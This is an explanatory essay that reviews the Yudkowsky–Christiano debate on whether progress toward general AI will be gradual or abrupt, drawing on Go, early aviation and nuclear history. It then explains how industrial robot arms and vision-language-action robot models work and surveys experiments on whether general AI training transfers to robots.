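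The example shows that investors can overlook something for weeks, but Christiano's model fails only if nearly all of them overlook the path to AGI for years. Yudkowsky believed that oversights like this are common. He used the investor Peter Thiel's word "secrets" for important facts that people could know but few do. He said Christiano's forecast would hold only in a world where the path to AGI was not a secret to anybody with money. He granted that such a world was possible, and that chip manufacturing already looked rather like it, but he did not accept it as the default.

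### Go: sixteen years of progress in five

The two men tested these ideas most carefully on the board game Go. Go players, like chess players, use Elo ratings, in which a 200-point lead means that the stronger player should score about 76%. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year before DeepMind took up the game. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned the game by playing against itself, and Christiano put it about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took about five, so AlphaZero arrived about 11 years ahead of the earlier trend.

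He then corrected the 11-year figure for two problems. Faster hardware during play accounted for at least two of the years, and ratings based on a program's games against versions of itself tend to exaggerate the gaps at the top. That exaggeration is plausible because a lead of 3,200 points implies odds of 100 million to one, which nobody could check by having the two programs play each other. These corrections brought him to between seven and nine years, but his final guess, all things considered, was ten. Earlier that morning he had said five or six, and he admitted that the difference was large.

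Christiano thought the famous victories over human champions were less surprising than AlphaZero's final strength. Go programs had reached a good amateur level by 2012 and had been improving by about one stone a year since 1980. (A stone is a unit of handicap, worth about 230 Elo points in DeepMind's conversion.) By 2016, the first version of AlphaGo was four to five stones stronger than the 2012 programs, and one of those stones came from extra computing power during play. On these figures, AlphaGo was roughly on trend when it first beat a professional. DeepMind then added about eight more stones very quickly.

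Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had searched for a unit that made the past look predictable. Going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years seemed to him an enormous leap. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that measuring skill in stones was only another way of writing Elo points. That answers the charge that the graph was made with hindsight, but few people seem to have used it to forecast. Yudkowsky recalled that expert forecasters gave AlphaGo only a 20% chance against Lee Sedol, and that he had not disagreed with them. Christiano said that an earlier research paper had made AlphaGo quite easy to see coming. Yudkowsky asked whether he had said so at the time, and Christiano offered to look through his old comments.

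Under the investment model, the jump in Go happened because so little effort had gone into the game before. Individual programmers had held the record until a large laboratory put a full team and far more computing power on the problem. Christiano thought a field jumps like this only once, when it makes that change. He expected a much smaller jump in chess, where people had been improving programs steadily for decades. In fields that many people worked on, such as translation, image recognition and driverless cars, he saw only "a long slog".

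Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the same facts. In 2015 companies were spending billions on better software, but a team of about 15 people at DeepMind still got far ahead in one area of it, because nobody else with similar resources was trying to build the same thing. He also thought AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI, yet had broken the trend in playing strength.

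So both views can explain Go, and the dispute is about whether the last step to AGI will be as neglected as Go was. Christiano agreed that AI's ability to improve AI would develop extremely fast if it developed as AlphaZero had.

In November 2021 Yudkowsky proposed a test closer to general AI. A new program, EfficientZero, had learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames, and by one estimate the most sample-efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as many. Yudkowsky thought such a jump, in an area where DeepMind had worked hard, might contradict Christiano's view. Christiano answered that MuZero had never held the record for learning from so little play, and that a much smaller academic group had. He guessed that the field had improved fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and fourfold in the year after, so the new result was fast progress but not astonishing.

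He also said that if DeepMind had put as much effort into the problem in 2020 and made no significant progress, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10% to 20% chance of a big advance. This makes "crowded" something outsiders could measure. Yudkowsky replied that if people could neglect this problem for two years, they could also neglect whatever problem came just before AGI.

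### The Wright Flyer and the atomic pile

Yudkowsky's favourite historical examples were the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 and the first atomic pile, a stack of uranium and graphite built at the University of Chicago in 1942. Both came from small groups. The Wrights' budget was tiny compared with what the world spent on improving travel, and the pile was a tiny part of military research. He also thought that neither had a useful predecessor. The Wrights had built earlier machines, but none that flew 80% slower. A pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction existed only an hour before the one that could.

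Christiano did not dispute that the Flyer was new. He pointed out that aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered, and that aviation became an ordinary industry in the meantime. He added that so few people had been working on flight because the first machine was worth so little. Bensinger contrasted the view that the Wrights knew a secret with Christiano's view, in which everyone knew roughly where the treasure was and knew that it would not make them rich.

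The public's reaction to the Wrights fits neither account neatly. *Blaming Wilbur and Orville* (2015) reports that many people discounted the brothers' claim to have flown in 1903, and that the two became international heroes only after their first public flights in 1908. The aeroplane changed almost nothing in those five years, as Christiano would expect. But most of the world did not believe in the prototype during that time, so a weak first version is not always a visible warning.

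The pile looks similar when judged by what it could do. When it first ran, it produced about half a watt, far too little to light a bulb. It was important because it led to the bomb, which took more than two further years and a huge industrial programme. Christiano estimated that the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, cost tens of billions of dollars, and that the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending at the time. He did not think it was a coincidence that the bomb came from a country that spent so much on weapons. He also guessed that nuclear weapons needed a few more years and a few tens of billions more dollars before they gave significantly more destruction or deterrence for the money than conventional ones.

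He still considered the bomb the most extreme case he knew of, and the limit of what seemed plausible for AI. By his estimate, the project cost only a couple of per cent of munitions spending, so a small share of a large field produced its most important weapon. Yudkowsky asked whether he would like to dismiss the atomic bomb too. One could argue, Yudkowsky said, that enough conventional bombs could have done most of what it did in the war, and somebody could surely draw a graph on which it looked like business as usual.

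These cases show that how abruptly a technology advances is a separate question from how much effort goes into it. Many people had tried to fly, and physics still allowed a fairly abrupt change from hopping to controlled flight. Bensinger argued that even a perfectly efficient market can't reflect undiscovered facts of physics. If an atomic bomb had been easy enough for one determined student to build in secret, a student might have built the first one. Shah replied that if new discoveries almost never have a large immediate effect in any field, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it, and that reason might well apply to AI.

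### Where does a field begin and end?

Under the investment model, crowded fields improve smoothly, so its predictions depend on what counts as a field. The reader who objected to the averaging argument also raised this problem. Few people were working on powered aeroplanes when the Wrights began, but many were working on flight, if that includes balloons and airships. If a small group one day invents a new method that leads to AGI, a defender of the model could say afterwards that AI was crowded but the new method was not, and a model that can explain every outcome this way would predict nothing.

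Christiano answered that the relevant field is everyone trying to reach a valuable goal, by whatever approach. For aeroplanes the goal might be carrying passengers or mail, and the Flyer did neither well. He accepted that new methods appear, but thought that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one and needs work to catch up. In a small field, nobody pays attention until it has overtaken the old method, while in a large field people notice earlier and invest a significant fraction of what they had been spending on the old one. He gave solar power, digital computers, early cars and deep learning itself as examples.

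If Christiano is right, an observer can plot the progress of both methods and estimate when they will cross. Suppose the old method improves by 20% a year, while the new one starts a tenth as good and doubles every year. The new method gains on the old by a factor of 1.67 a year and catches up after about four and a half years. If it improves tenfold every year instead, it catches up after about 13 months. So there would be some warning, but how much depends on how fast the new method improves, and Christiano's general argument doesn't establish that rate.

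Whether progress looks steady or sudden also depends on whether outsiders can see the new method. Christiano named one exception, a private project that puts in perhaps 20 person-years of work before it announces anything. Outsiders then see a jump, even though the laboratory saw steady improvement. He thought such cases were becoming rarer because a project of that size was getting smaller compared with the whole field.

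The reader accepted part of this and suggested that the first version of a new idea is often little or no better than what came before, but that progress is faster from then on. In that case, forecasters can trust the old trend only until the new method appears. Christiano agreed more than one might expect. He thought it fairly unlikely that AI would look very different within five years, but reasonably likely within twenty. His version of the shared-technology view therefore allows AGI to come from something other than a scaled-up GPT-3, as long as whatever replaces GPT-3 also becomes a widely used and well-funded technology before it becomes overwhelming.

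The reader pointed out that a technology goes from an idea to a working demonstration, then a laboratory record, and finally a product. An AI might become dangerous before it becomes a product, since it would not need a polished interface or paying customers. In that case, the years that most inventions take to become products would not serve as a warning period.

Yudkowsky's other favourite examples were companies. He asked where to find the earlier firm that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value. Another participant replied in the comments that one should look at all startups, not only the winners. If startups as a group returned 100% a year while everything else returned 5%, that would seriously undermine the idea of an efficient market. If they returned 10% on average, with a few huge successes and many failures, they would be an ordinary risky investment. This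 is a fair answer about profits, but average returns can be smooth even when one company in a thousand suddenly becomes enormous, and for AGI one such jump might be enough.

### Counting sudden jumps in history

Both sides relied on examples they had chosen themselves. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a more systematic attempt by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. For each technology, the researchers took a measure, such as the height reached by a man-made object, fitted a trend to the earlier records, and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record was worth. Across 38 trends, they found ten events that clearly produced a jump worth more than a century of earlier progress. The first nuclear weapons were among them, judged by the energy they released for their weight.

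The rate of ten in 38 is higher than it would be for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps. The results also depend on the shape of the earlier trend. Some measures rise by a fixed amount each year and others by a fixed percentage, and a record far above a straight-line trend may be close to an exponential one.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate the rate without this bias by listing technologies first and then checking each for a jump. He arrived at 24%. Shah thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps as low as the 5% he had used before. Even at 24%, progress is usually gradual, but jumps are far too common to treat as freak events.

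Many of the large jumps were in measures that people did not care about very much. In 1918 the German army shelled Paris with the Paris Gun, which fired a shell to a height of about 40 kilometres, roughly six times the previous record. The gun frightened Parisians but achieved little else. Similarly, an AI laboratory can often raise benchmark scores quickly without producing anything of comparable economic value. This supports Christiano, whose claim was mainly about abilities that people would pay a lot for.

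Other jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, cut the record crossing time abruptly, because aeroplanes were already much faster than any ship by the time they could carry enough fuel. If the Flyer of 1903 had had the range, the jump would have been small. Aeroplanes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, and those gains all showed up at once when their range, which had also improved gradually, became long enough for the crossing.

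The Atlantic crossing fits the view that general intelligence will come from shared technology, because the plane was a modified bomber from a large, well-funded industry. It also fits Yudkowsky's warning that steady improvement in the parts can produce a sudden change in the result. His example is a self-driving car that is worth little until it can handle the last 1% of road situations.

AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, is not on the list, although people often describe it as a sudden breakthrough. Christiano had forecast that world economic output would double over four years before it doubled over one. He chose this forecast partly because he believed that skipping the slower doubling would be faster than anything in history. But AI Impacts had examined estimates of output over the past several thousand years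 and found two occasions, around the agricultural revolution, when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano conceded the error but remained sceptical of the estimates, which come mostly from guesses about ancient populations and assume that output per person barely changed. He expected later revisions to make the two accelerations look milder.

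## How factory robots are controlled, and where general AI models come in

Christiano's claim that it is all the same technology was about machine learning, which most factory robots use little or not at all. The controller of a conventional robot arm uses trigonometry and settings chosen by an engineer. Some newer robots use models that share most of their design with a chatbot, and a laboratory can use such a model to control an ordinary industrial arm. Comparing the two designs shows which parts of a robot general AI can supply.

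### A conventional factory arm

An industrial arm is a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint. Most arms have six joints, because placing a tool anywhere and at any angle means controlling six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. An engineer programs the arm by drawing a path in design software, or by moving the arm to each important position and storing it. Engineers call the second method teaching, although the robot only repeats the stored positions and doesn't learn in the sense used in AI.

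The list usually specifies where the tool should be, but the motors can only turn joints. Software therefore has to calculate the joint angles that put the tool there. This calculation is called inverse kinematics.

Take an arm with only a shoulder and an elbow, moving in a vertical plane. Both links are half a metre long, and the hand has to reach a point 0.7 metres out from the shoulder and 0.1 metres above it. By Pythagoras, the squared distance to that point is 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50. The law of cosines then gives the elbow's bend:

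cos(bend) = (0.50 − 0.5² − 0.5²) / (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0

The elbow must therefore bend by 90°. The line from the shoulder to the target rises 8.1° above the horizontal, and because the links are equal in length, the upper link has to point 45° to one side of that line, either 53.1° above the horizontal or 36.9° below it. At 53.1°, the elbow is 0.3 metres out and 0.4 metres up, and the second link runs another 0.4 metres out and 0.3 metres down to the target. The other solution puts the elbow 0.3 metres below the shoulder, possibly inside the table, so a programmer would choose the first.

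Suppose the hand has to weld a straight seam from there to a point 0.5 metres out and 0.5 metres up. That point is just as far from the shoulder, so the elbow needs the same 90° bend at both ends and the shoulder only has to turn from 53.1° to 90°. But turning the shoulder alone would swing the hand along an arc that is 3.6 centimetres off the seam in the middle. To keep the hand on the seam, the software divides the line into closely spaced points and solves the equations again for each one. The elbow's bend increases to 95.7° halfway along, then returns to 90°. An arm with six joints needs longer equations, but most commercial arms have a wrist whose three axes meet at a single point, so the software can solve the equations with a formula instead of by repeated approximation.

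The motors then have to reach those angles despite friction and weight. A sensor in each joint measures the actual angle many times a second, and a feedback controller compares it with the intended one. A common type, the PD controller, sets the turning force to one constant times the error plus another constant times the rate at which the error is changing. Suppose the shoulder is 1° short of its target and closing the gap at 4° a second, and an engineer has set the constants at 50 and 5. The motor then applies 50 × 1 − 5 × 4 = 30 newton-metres. The second term slows the arm so that it doesn't overshoot. If holding the arm up takes 10 newton-metres, the arm will settle 0.2° short, because the controller needs an error of that size to produce enough force. The hand is then about 2.5 millimetres too low, which is why many controllers also add up past errors or calculate the arm's weight in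 advance.

None of these steps involves learning or checks that there is anything to weld. If a car door lies two centimetres to the left of where it lay when the engineer stored the path, the arm will still follow that path and weld in the wrong place. Factories prevent this with fixtures, which are clamps and locating pins that hold every part in the same position. Fixtures remove variation that the robot can't handle, as Yudkowsky's fenced-off roads would for a mediocre self-driving car.

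### How much learning there is in factories

When factory robots use machine learning, it is often to interpret camera images. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of small robot arms, has advertised a system that recognises parts with deep learning, so that a factory can do without fixtures and change batches faster, according to the trade publication Drives and Controls. In such a system, the neural network only has to find the part, and inverse kinematics and feedback control can move the arm as before.

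The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. It doesn't report how many use learned control, in which a trained network produces the movements themselves. In a Universal Robots survey, which The Robot Report covered in *UR survey shows 48% of manufacturers plan to invest in AI* (2024), more than half of nearly 1,200 manufacturers in North America and Europe said they already used AI and machine learning in production. But that share could include companies that use AI only to inspect photographs of their products.

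The share of factory robots that use learned control is almost certainly small. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, so even if all of them had used it, they would have made up only about 12% of the global stock. Most new robots do jobs that suit a fixed path: 59% handle parts and load machines, and 16% weld and solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. Google DeepMind's announcement *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) also describes most robots as either pre-programmed or remotely operated by people.

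The number of factory robots is a bad measure of progress in AI, even for someone who holds the shared-technology view. A country could double its stock of conventional robot arms without using anything that a language model needs.

### From a camera image to a motor command

Robots working in an unfamiliar kitchen can't rely on fixtures. The main design for them is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually build one from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks.

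One example is a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. About 4 billion of them started out in Gemma 3, a Google model that handles images and text. Physical Intelligence added an "action expert", a smaller network with 860 million parameters that produces the movements.

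The model takes images from up to four cameras, one facing forward, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the back. Software resizes each image to 448 by 448 pixels, and part of the network converts it into tokens, lists of numbers in the same format the model uses for pieces of words. Each camera can also supply up to six earlier frames, taken a second apart, which the network compresses so that they need no more tokens than a single image. The model also receives the robot's measured joint angles.

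Besides the task, such as peeling vegetables, the written instruction can include the next step (pick up the peeler), how long the whole task should take, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot makes a mistake. Physical Intelligence added these labels because it also trained the model on clumsy and failed attempts, which it marked as such. When the robot is working, the instruction always specifies a score of 5 and no mistakes.

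Because words and images now have the same format, the network can connect the word "peeler" with the part of the image that shows one, so nobody has to write a program that finds peelers. Gemma 3 learned to make such connections from pictures and text before any robot was involved. This ability is the most obvious thing that robotics gets from general AI.

The action expert uses the results to produce a "chunk", a run of 50 movement commands. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot performs only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new chunk based on more recent images. The company simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training so that the movement stays smooth until the next chunk arrives.

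After that, the process is the same as in the two-joint arm. If the model outputs hand positions instead of joint angles, ordinary inverse kinematics converts them. A simple PD controller then turns the commands into motor forces. The model's 5 billion parameters replace the stored path, so the robot no longer needs fixtures.

### Predicting movements like words, or all at once

A network of this kind can produce movements in two main ways. The older and simpler way is to treat them as words. An engineer divides the range of each movement into steps, gives each step its own token, and trains the model to predict the next token, as a language model does with text.

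This reuses the language model's machinery almost unchanged, but it is coarse. If the hand can move across one metre and the engineer divides that range into 256 steps, each step is about 4 millimetres wide, and rounding to the middle of a step can put the hand up to 2 millimetres off. That is accurate enough to pick up a towel but not to plug in a cable. Dividing joint angles can be worse. If a joint turns through a full circle in 256 steps, each step is 1.4°, and one step of the shoulder in the two-joint arm above moves the hand about 17 millimetres. Using 4,096 steps would reduce that to about 1 millimetre, but the model would have to learn many more tokens from the same demonstrations.

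It is also slow. A robot with two six-joint arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers for each command, so a chunk of 50 commands takes 700 tokens. If the model needs five milliseconds per token, it takes 3.5 seconds to generate one second of movement. Much of that work is redundant because each position in a smooth movement is close to the one before. A method called FAST uses this redundancy to compress the sequence, so the model has fewer tokens to predict (*Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models*, 2026).

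The alternative is to generate the whole chunk at once as continuous numbers, usually by flow matching. During training, the software takes a real movement *a* from a demonstration and random noise *e*, and mixes them as (1 − *t*) × *e* + *t* × *a*, where *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real movement). The network receives the mixture, along with the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference *a* − *e*, which is the direction from the noise to the movement. To produce a new movement, it starts from fresh noise and adjusts it in a few short steps, each in the direction it predicts.

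For example, suppose the right command for one joint is 0.30 and the noise is −0.50. The difference is 0.80, so each of five equal steps adds 0.16, and the value goes from −0.50 through −0.34, −0.18, −0.02 and 0.14 to 0.30. The π0.7 model also takes five steps, but it updates every number in the chunk at once and makes a new prediction at each step. It needs five runs of the smaller network, where the simple token method would need 700 predictions, and it doesn't round commands to a fixed set of values.

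Starting from noise helps because people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network trained to predict a single movement with the smallest average error will reach straight into the cup. With flow matching, some starting noise leads to the left, some to the right, and hardly any to the middle.

Many recent models use both methods. In π0.7, the large part of the network learns by predicting FAST tokens, while the action expert learns flow matching from the large part's internal activity. The training software keeps the action expert's corrections from reaching the large part, which makes the large part's learning more stable. According to *WB-WAM* (2026), a humanoid model called Ψ0 first learns from tokens, and its developers then freeze the large part completely while they train a continuous action expert on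 top.

Researchers are still changing the part that produces movement. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* starts from the robot's most recent movements instead of noise, since the next movement will probably resemble them. *MambaAct* (2026) keeps the image and language part of an earlier Physical Intelligence model and replaces its action expert with one a tenth of the size, built on a different kind of network. On a real robot, this cut the time spent turning noise into movement by 59%. The movement part seems fairly easy to swap, at least when the image and language part stays the same.

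### Slow reasoning above fast control

A robot pouring coffee needs new commands every few hundredths of a second, but a large reasoning model can take several seconds to answer. Designers therefore have a slow model direct a fast one.

Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model made the division inside a single system. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a large network that runs in a data centre and answers within 160 milliseconds, and a small one on the robot's own computer that turns the answers into movements. Getting from camera image to commands takes about 250 milliseconds. A hand moving at half a metre a second covers 12.5 centimetres in that time, so the robot receives commands in chunks rather than waiting for each one, and carries out 50 a second.

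NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, is divided the same way, into two parts with names borrowed from psychology. "System 2", an image and language model, interprets the images and the instruction, and "System 1" generates the movements by flow matching. *GR00T N1* (2025) reports that the image and language model has 1.34 billion of the 2.2 billion parameters. That model came from outside robotics, and a later version of GR00T uses a different one, according to NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.6* (2025).

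Google DeepMind has since added a separate planner. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives the example of a request to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. A reasoning model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, decides which clothes to take, and sends the action model instructions such as packing the rain jacket. The action model splits each instruction into steps that take a few seconds each. It can also describe simple motions in words, such as moving the gripper to the left, before it performs them. This makes both stages easier, because describing the motion uses what the model learned from text and images, and performing it only requires connecting a short phrase with a short movement.

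The successor planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, came out in July 2026 and no longer depends on a particular action model. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain that developers can connect any action model or navigation program to it as a tool, just as it can use Google Search. They also tested it with a person operating the robot remotely in place of the action model. The planner plans the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one.

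This is the clearest case of general AI and robotics sharing a technology, because the planner calls a robot arm the same way it calls other software. It also means that the planner's reasoning can improve a great deal without the arm becoming more skilful. For example, a better planner will stop a robot from packing sandals for a wet week in London, but it won't help much with a gripper that keeps dropping clothes.

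Delays also remain. NVIDIA presented GR00T 2 in November 2026 and combined it with a separate language model that divides long jobs into steps. In a rubbish-sorting test, the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). Predicting movements takes much less time, at 124 milliseconds per prediction in a smaller version that runs inside a humanoid.

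Most vision-language-action models were developed from systems that describe images in words, but GR00T 2 was developed from Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of models for simulating the physical world. It predicts a video of the next few seconds and the movements that would make it happen. NVIDIA calls this design a world action model. The reasoning is that a model that can predict how a towel will fold has already learned much of what it needs to fold one. Small modules for each type of robot then convert the shared plan into motor commands, as the Russian technology site iXBT explains in *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026).

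Even the newest designs still use conventional controllers for low-level control. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the technical summary of a model that runs on the robot, recommends separate low-level controllers for balance, force and collision avoidance, along with safety mechanisms built for the particular hardware. Even if a neural network picks the right movement 99.9% of the time, factory operators will still want a simpler system to stop the arm when a person steps in front of it.

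### An inventory of the parts

The table sorts the parts of a modern robot system by where they come from.

| Part | Origin | What robot developers change |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer networks, gradient descent, AI chips | General AI | Nothing essential |
| Image and language model | General AI | They continue its training on robot data |
| Planner | General AI | They train it further on space, progress and physical tasks |
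| Video or image prediction | General AI | They add video of robots and of people at work |
| Flow matching | General AI | They apply it to movements instead of pictures |
| Movement tokens | Adapted from language models | They design the tokens for movement |
| Action expert | Robotics, with a general type of network | They train it on recorded movements |
| Modules for one type of robot | Robotics | They build or retrain them for each body |
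| Inverse kinematics, feedback control, safety stops | Conventional robotics | Little |
| Motors, sensors, grippers | Conventional robotics | They choose them for the job |

Most of the parameters in the robot models π0.7 and GR00T N1 came from general AI models. About four fifths of π0.7 started out as Gemma 3, and about three fifths of GR00T N1 started out as a general image and language model. These shares exaggerate the overlap a little, because further training changes the borrowed parameters too. They also don't measure how difficult or important each part is. The robot can't move without its PD controller, which has only two constants for each joint.

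The methods in the table overlap even more than the parameters do. Physical Intelligence uses flow matching in the same system to generate both movements and pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The picture generator is a modified version of BAGEL, an image model that had nothing to do with robots. Christiano was therefore right about shared methods for this newer kind of robot, but not for the millions of conventional arms.

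It is harder to tell from a list of parts whether robots and general AI also share their main unsolved problem. In most of these designs, robotics borrows from general AI, but general AI gets nothing back. Physical Intelligence built a robot model from Gemma 3, for example, and this did not improve Gemma 3. Yudkowsky and Christiano both accepted in 2021 that the borrowing goes in this direction. Someone who thinks general AI is a separate branch can accept every row of the table and still argue that robotics uses general AI without contributing to it.

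There are early signs that general models are also borrowing from robotics. NVIDIA says it trained Cosmos 3, the latest model in that family, on 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million samples of physical action, including driving and handling objects. The action data is part of the general model's own training rather than something a robotics company adds afterwards. If models trained this way understand the physical world better even when they aren't controlling a robot, work on robots will have contributed to general intelligence, as the shared-technology view predicts.

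## Experiments on whether general training improves robots

A list of shared parts does not show that general training makes a robot better at its work. Researchers test that by changing one thing in a robot model's training, keeping everything else the same, and counting how often the robot succeeds. If training on other tasks or data makes the robot succeed more often, they call the improvement transfer. Transfer is good evidence of shared methods but much weaker evidence about the main unsolved problem, because general training can help robots even if robotics does not explain how to build general intelligence.

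### Starting from web data or from nothing

In an early test at Google DeepMind, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023, *RT-2*) took a network already trained on web text and images and trained it further on demonstrations from 13 robots, recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen. They also trained the same 5-billion-parameter network from scratch, starting with random parameters. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, a one-armed mobile robot succeeded 9% of the time using the network trained from scratch and 42% using the web-trained one. Including some web data in the robot training raised the 42% to 44%. A web-trained network with 55 billion parameters reached 52% without web data in the robot training and 63% with it. The study included about 6,000 trials.

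Later experiments found the same advantage. In *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from nine types of robot arm. In *VLM4VLA* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues repeated it in simulators with three general image and language models. The table gives their figures for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL model. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports a similar test of a general visual model.

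| Source | Test | Pretrained start | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brohan and colleagues | Real robot, unfamiliar objects and places | 42% | 9% |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Real robot, unfamiliar objects and places | 47% | 1% |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Real robot, skills found only in other robots' data | 48.7% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Calvin simulator, average tasks completed out of five | 3.86 | 1.38 |
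| Zhang and colleagues | SimplerEnv simulator | 48% | 15.75% |
| *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* | LIBERO simulator | 97.45% | 71.15% |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. On LIBERO, even a model that starts from random weights completes most tasks, and the gap narrowed to 97.65% against 84.4% in a second version of that comparison.

These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of web training, because a network with billions of parameters is too big to learn well from robot data alone. RT-1, an earlier Google model with 35 million parameters, is a fairer comparison. Brohan and colleagues found that RT-1 did about as well as RT-2 on tasks from the robot data and about half as well in unfamiliar conditions. Even RT-1 had some general training, because its image-processing part had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

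RT-2 gained knowledge of objects, words and symbols from the web, but no new movements. It could put an apple on the number 3 or take a can to a person wearing glasses, though no robot demonstration had included such instructions. One version carried out instructions like these more than three times as often as RT-1. Both sides already accepted this kind of transfer in 2021, so the result favours neither.

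### One kind of robot or many

O'Neill and colleagues also ran 3,600 trials on six robots to test whether data from one robot helps another. When a laboratory had little data of its own, a version of RT-1 trained on everyone's pooled data beat the laboratory's own model in four cases out of five, and its average success rate was 50% higher. Where there was already plenty of data for one robot, pooling lowered RT-1's success rate, from 92% to 73% on Google's robot and from 40% to 27% on a WidowX arm at Stanford. A pooled model with 55 billion parameters scored 91% and 50% on the same two tests, so RT-1 may have been too small to fit all the pooled data.

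The cleanest comparison is between two models with 55 billion parameters and the same web training. One was trained on demonstrations from Google's robot alone, the other on demonstrations from all nine types of robot. On skills that appeared only in data from another robot, the WidowX, Google's robot succeeded in 27.3% of trials with the first model and 75.8% with the second. Leaving out the WidowX data cut the second figure to 42.8%, so about two thirds of the gain depended on the WidowX demonstrations of those skills. On unfamiliar objects and places, the two models scored 62% and 61%. The other robots' data added particular skills but did not make the model better at handling novelty, perhaps because it had already gained what it could from web training.

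Physical Intelligence has since tried a harder transfer. Ai and colleagues had collected no laundry-folding data on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier than the arms that supplied most of their folding data. Their model, π0.7, folded shirts on the UR5e arms with 80% success. Ten people who averaged 375 hours' experience operating robots remotely, but had never folded shirts with these arms, achieved 80.6%. The model brought the gripper straight down, which suits the larger arms better, whereas the people who recorded the original demonstrations had often tilted it. This is impressive evidence for training on many robots, though it comes from the developer's own test. *Being-H0.5* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer to a different robot, but with low success rates and less precise movements.

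Pooling robot data can also make performance worse. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) reports that merging five sources of robot data into one model lowered average success on real robots by 10.8 percentage points. A method that gives less weight to unhelpful examples reduced the loss to 3.3 points. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) reports that when the data was full of poor attempts, joint training was worse on average than training on each robot alone. Several four-legged robots gained a lot from joint training, but two humanoids, which had few similar machines in the data, lost a lot. The harm did not appear when the data contained fewer poor attempts.

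Because transfer depends so much on how similar the robots' bodies are, it looks more like the reuse of particular skills than a general ability that data from any robot would improve. Some results are neutral. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that CrossFormer, a single network trained on 900,000 recordings from 20 types of robot, including drones and four-legged machines, matches models built for each robot. This is convenient for engineers, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything from the other robots that the specialized models lacked.

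Even a clear gain can be hard to interpret. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) points out that it might come from shared movements, a shared approach to the task, or just more varied images, which keep a model from relying on one camera angle or background. Only the first two would mean that one robot had learned how to do something from another's experience.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, reports an unusually careful test of whether training on many tasks helps with each one. The models were trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, covering more than 500 of the institute's own tasks along with public data. The tests included 1,800 real-world trials, with 50 attempts per task for each model under each condition. The order was random, and the people running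 the robots did not know which model they were testing.

Broad training followed by extra training on one task beat training on that task alone. A broadly trained model given 15% of the demonstrations for laying a breakfast table did better than a single-task model given all of them, which never finished the job. Without the extra training, the broad model was statistically level with the single-task model in five of eight comparisons on real robots and worse in the other three. These results suggest that broad training reduces the number of demonstrations a robot needs for a task but doesn't replace training on that task. The team later found an error in how it had processed the training data, which may have worsened the broad model's results.

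Robots may also be able to learn from videos of people. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) finds that such videos help only after a model has trained on enough different scenes, tasks and robots. With enough variety, the videos nearly doubled performance in settings that appeared only in the human data. A small experiment may therefore show no transfer even if a larger one would.

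### Does more data keep helping?

Language models improve fairly smoothly as developers add data, parameters and computing power, and several groups have looked for a similar pattern in robotics. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that a robot model scored an average of 0.28 without broad training on demonstrations, 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. The paper fits a power law to these results, a curve on which each tenfold increase in data cuts the remaining error by the same fraction.

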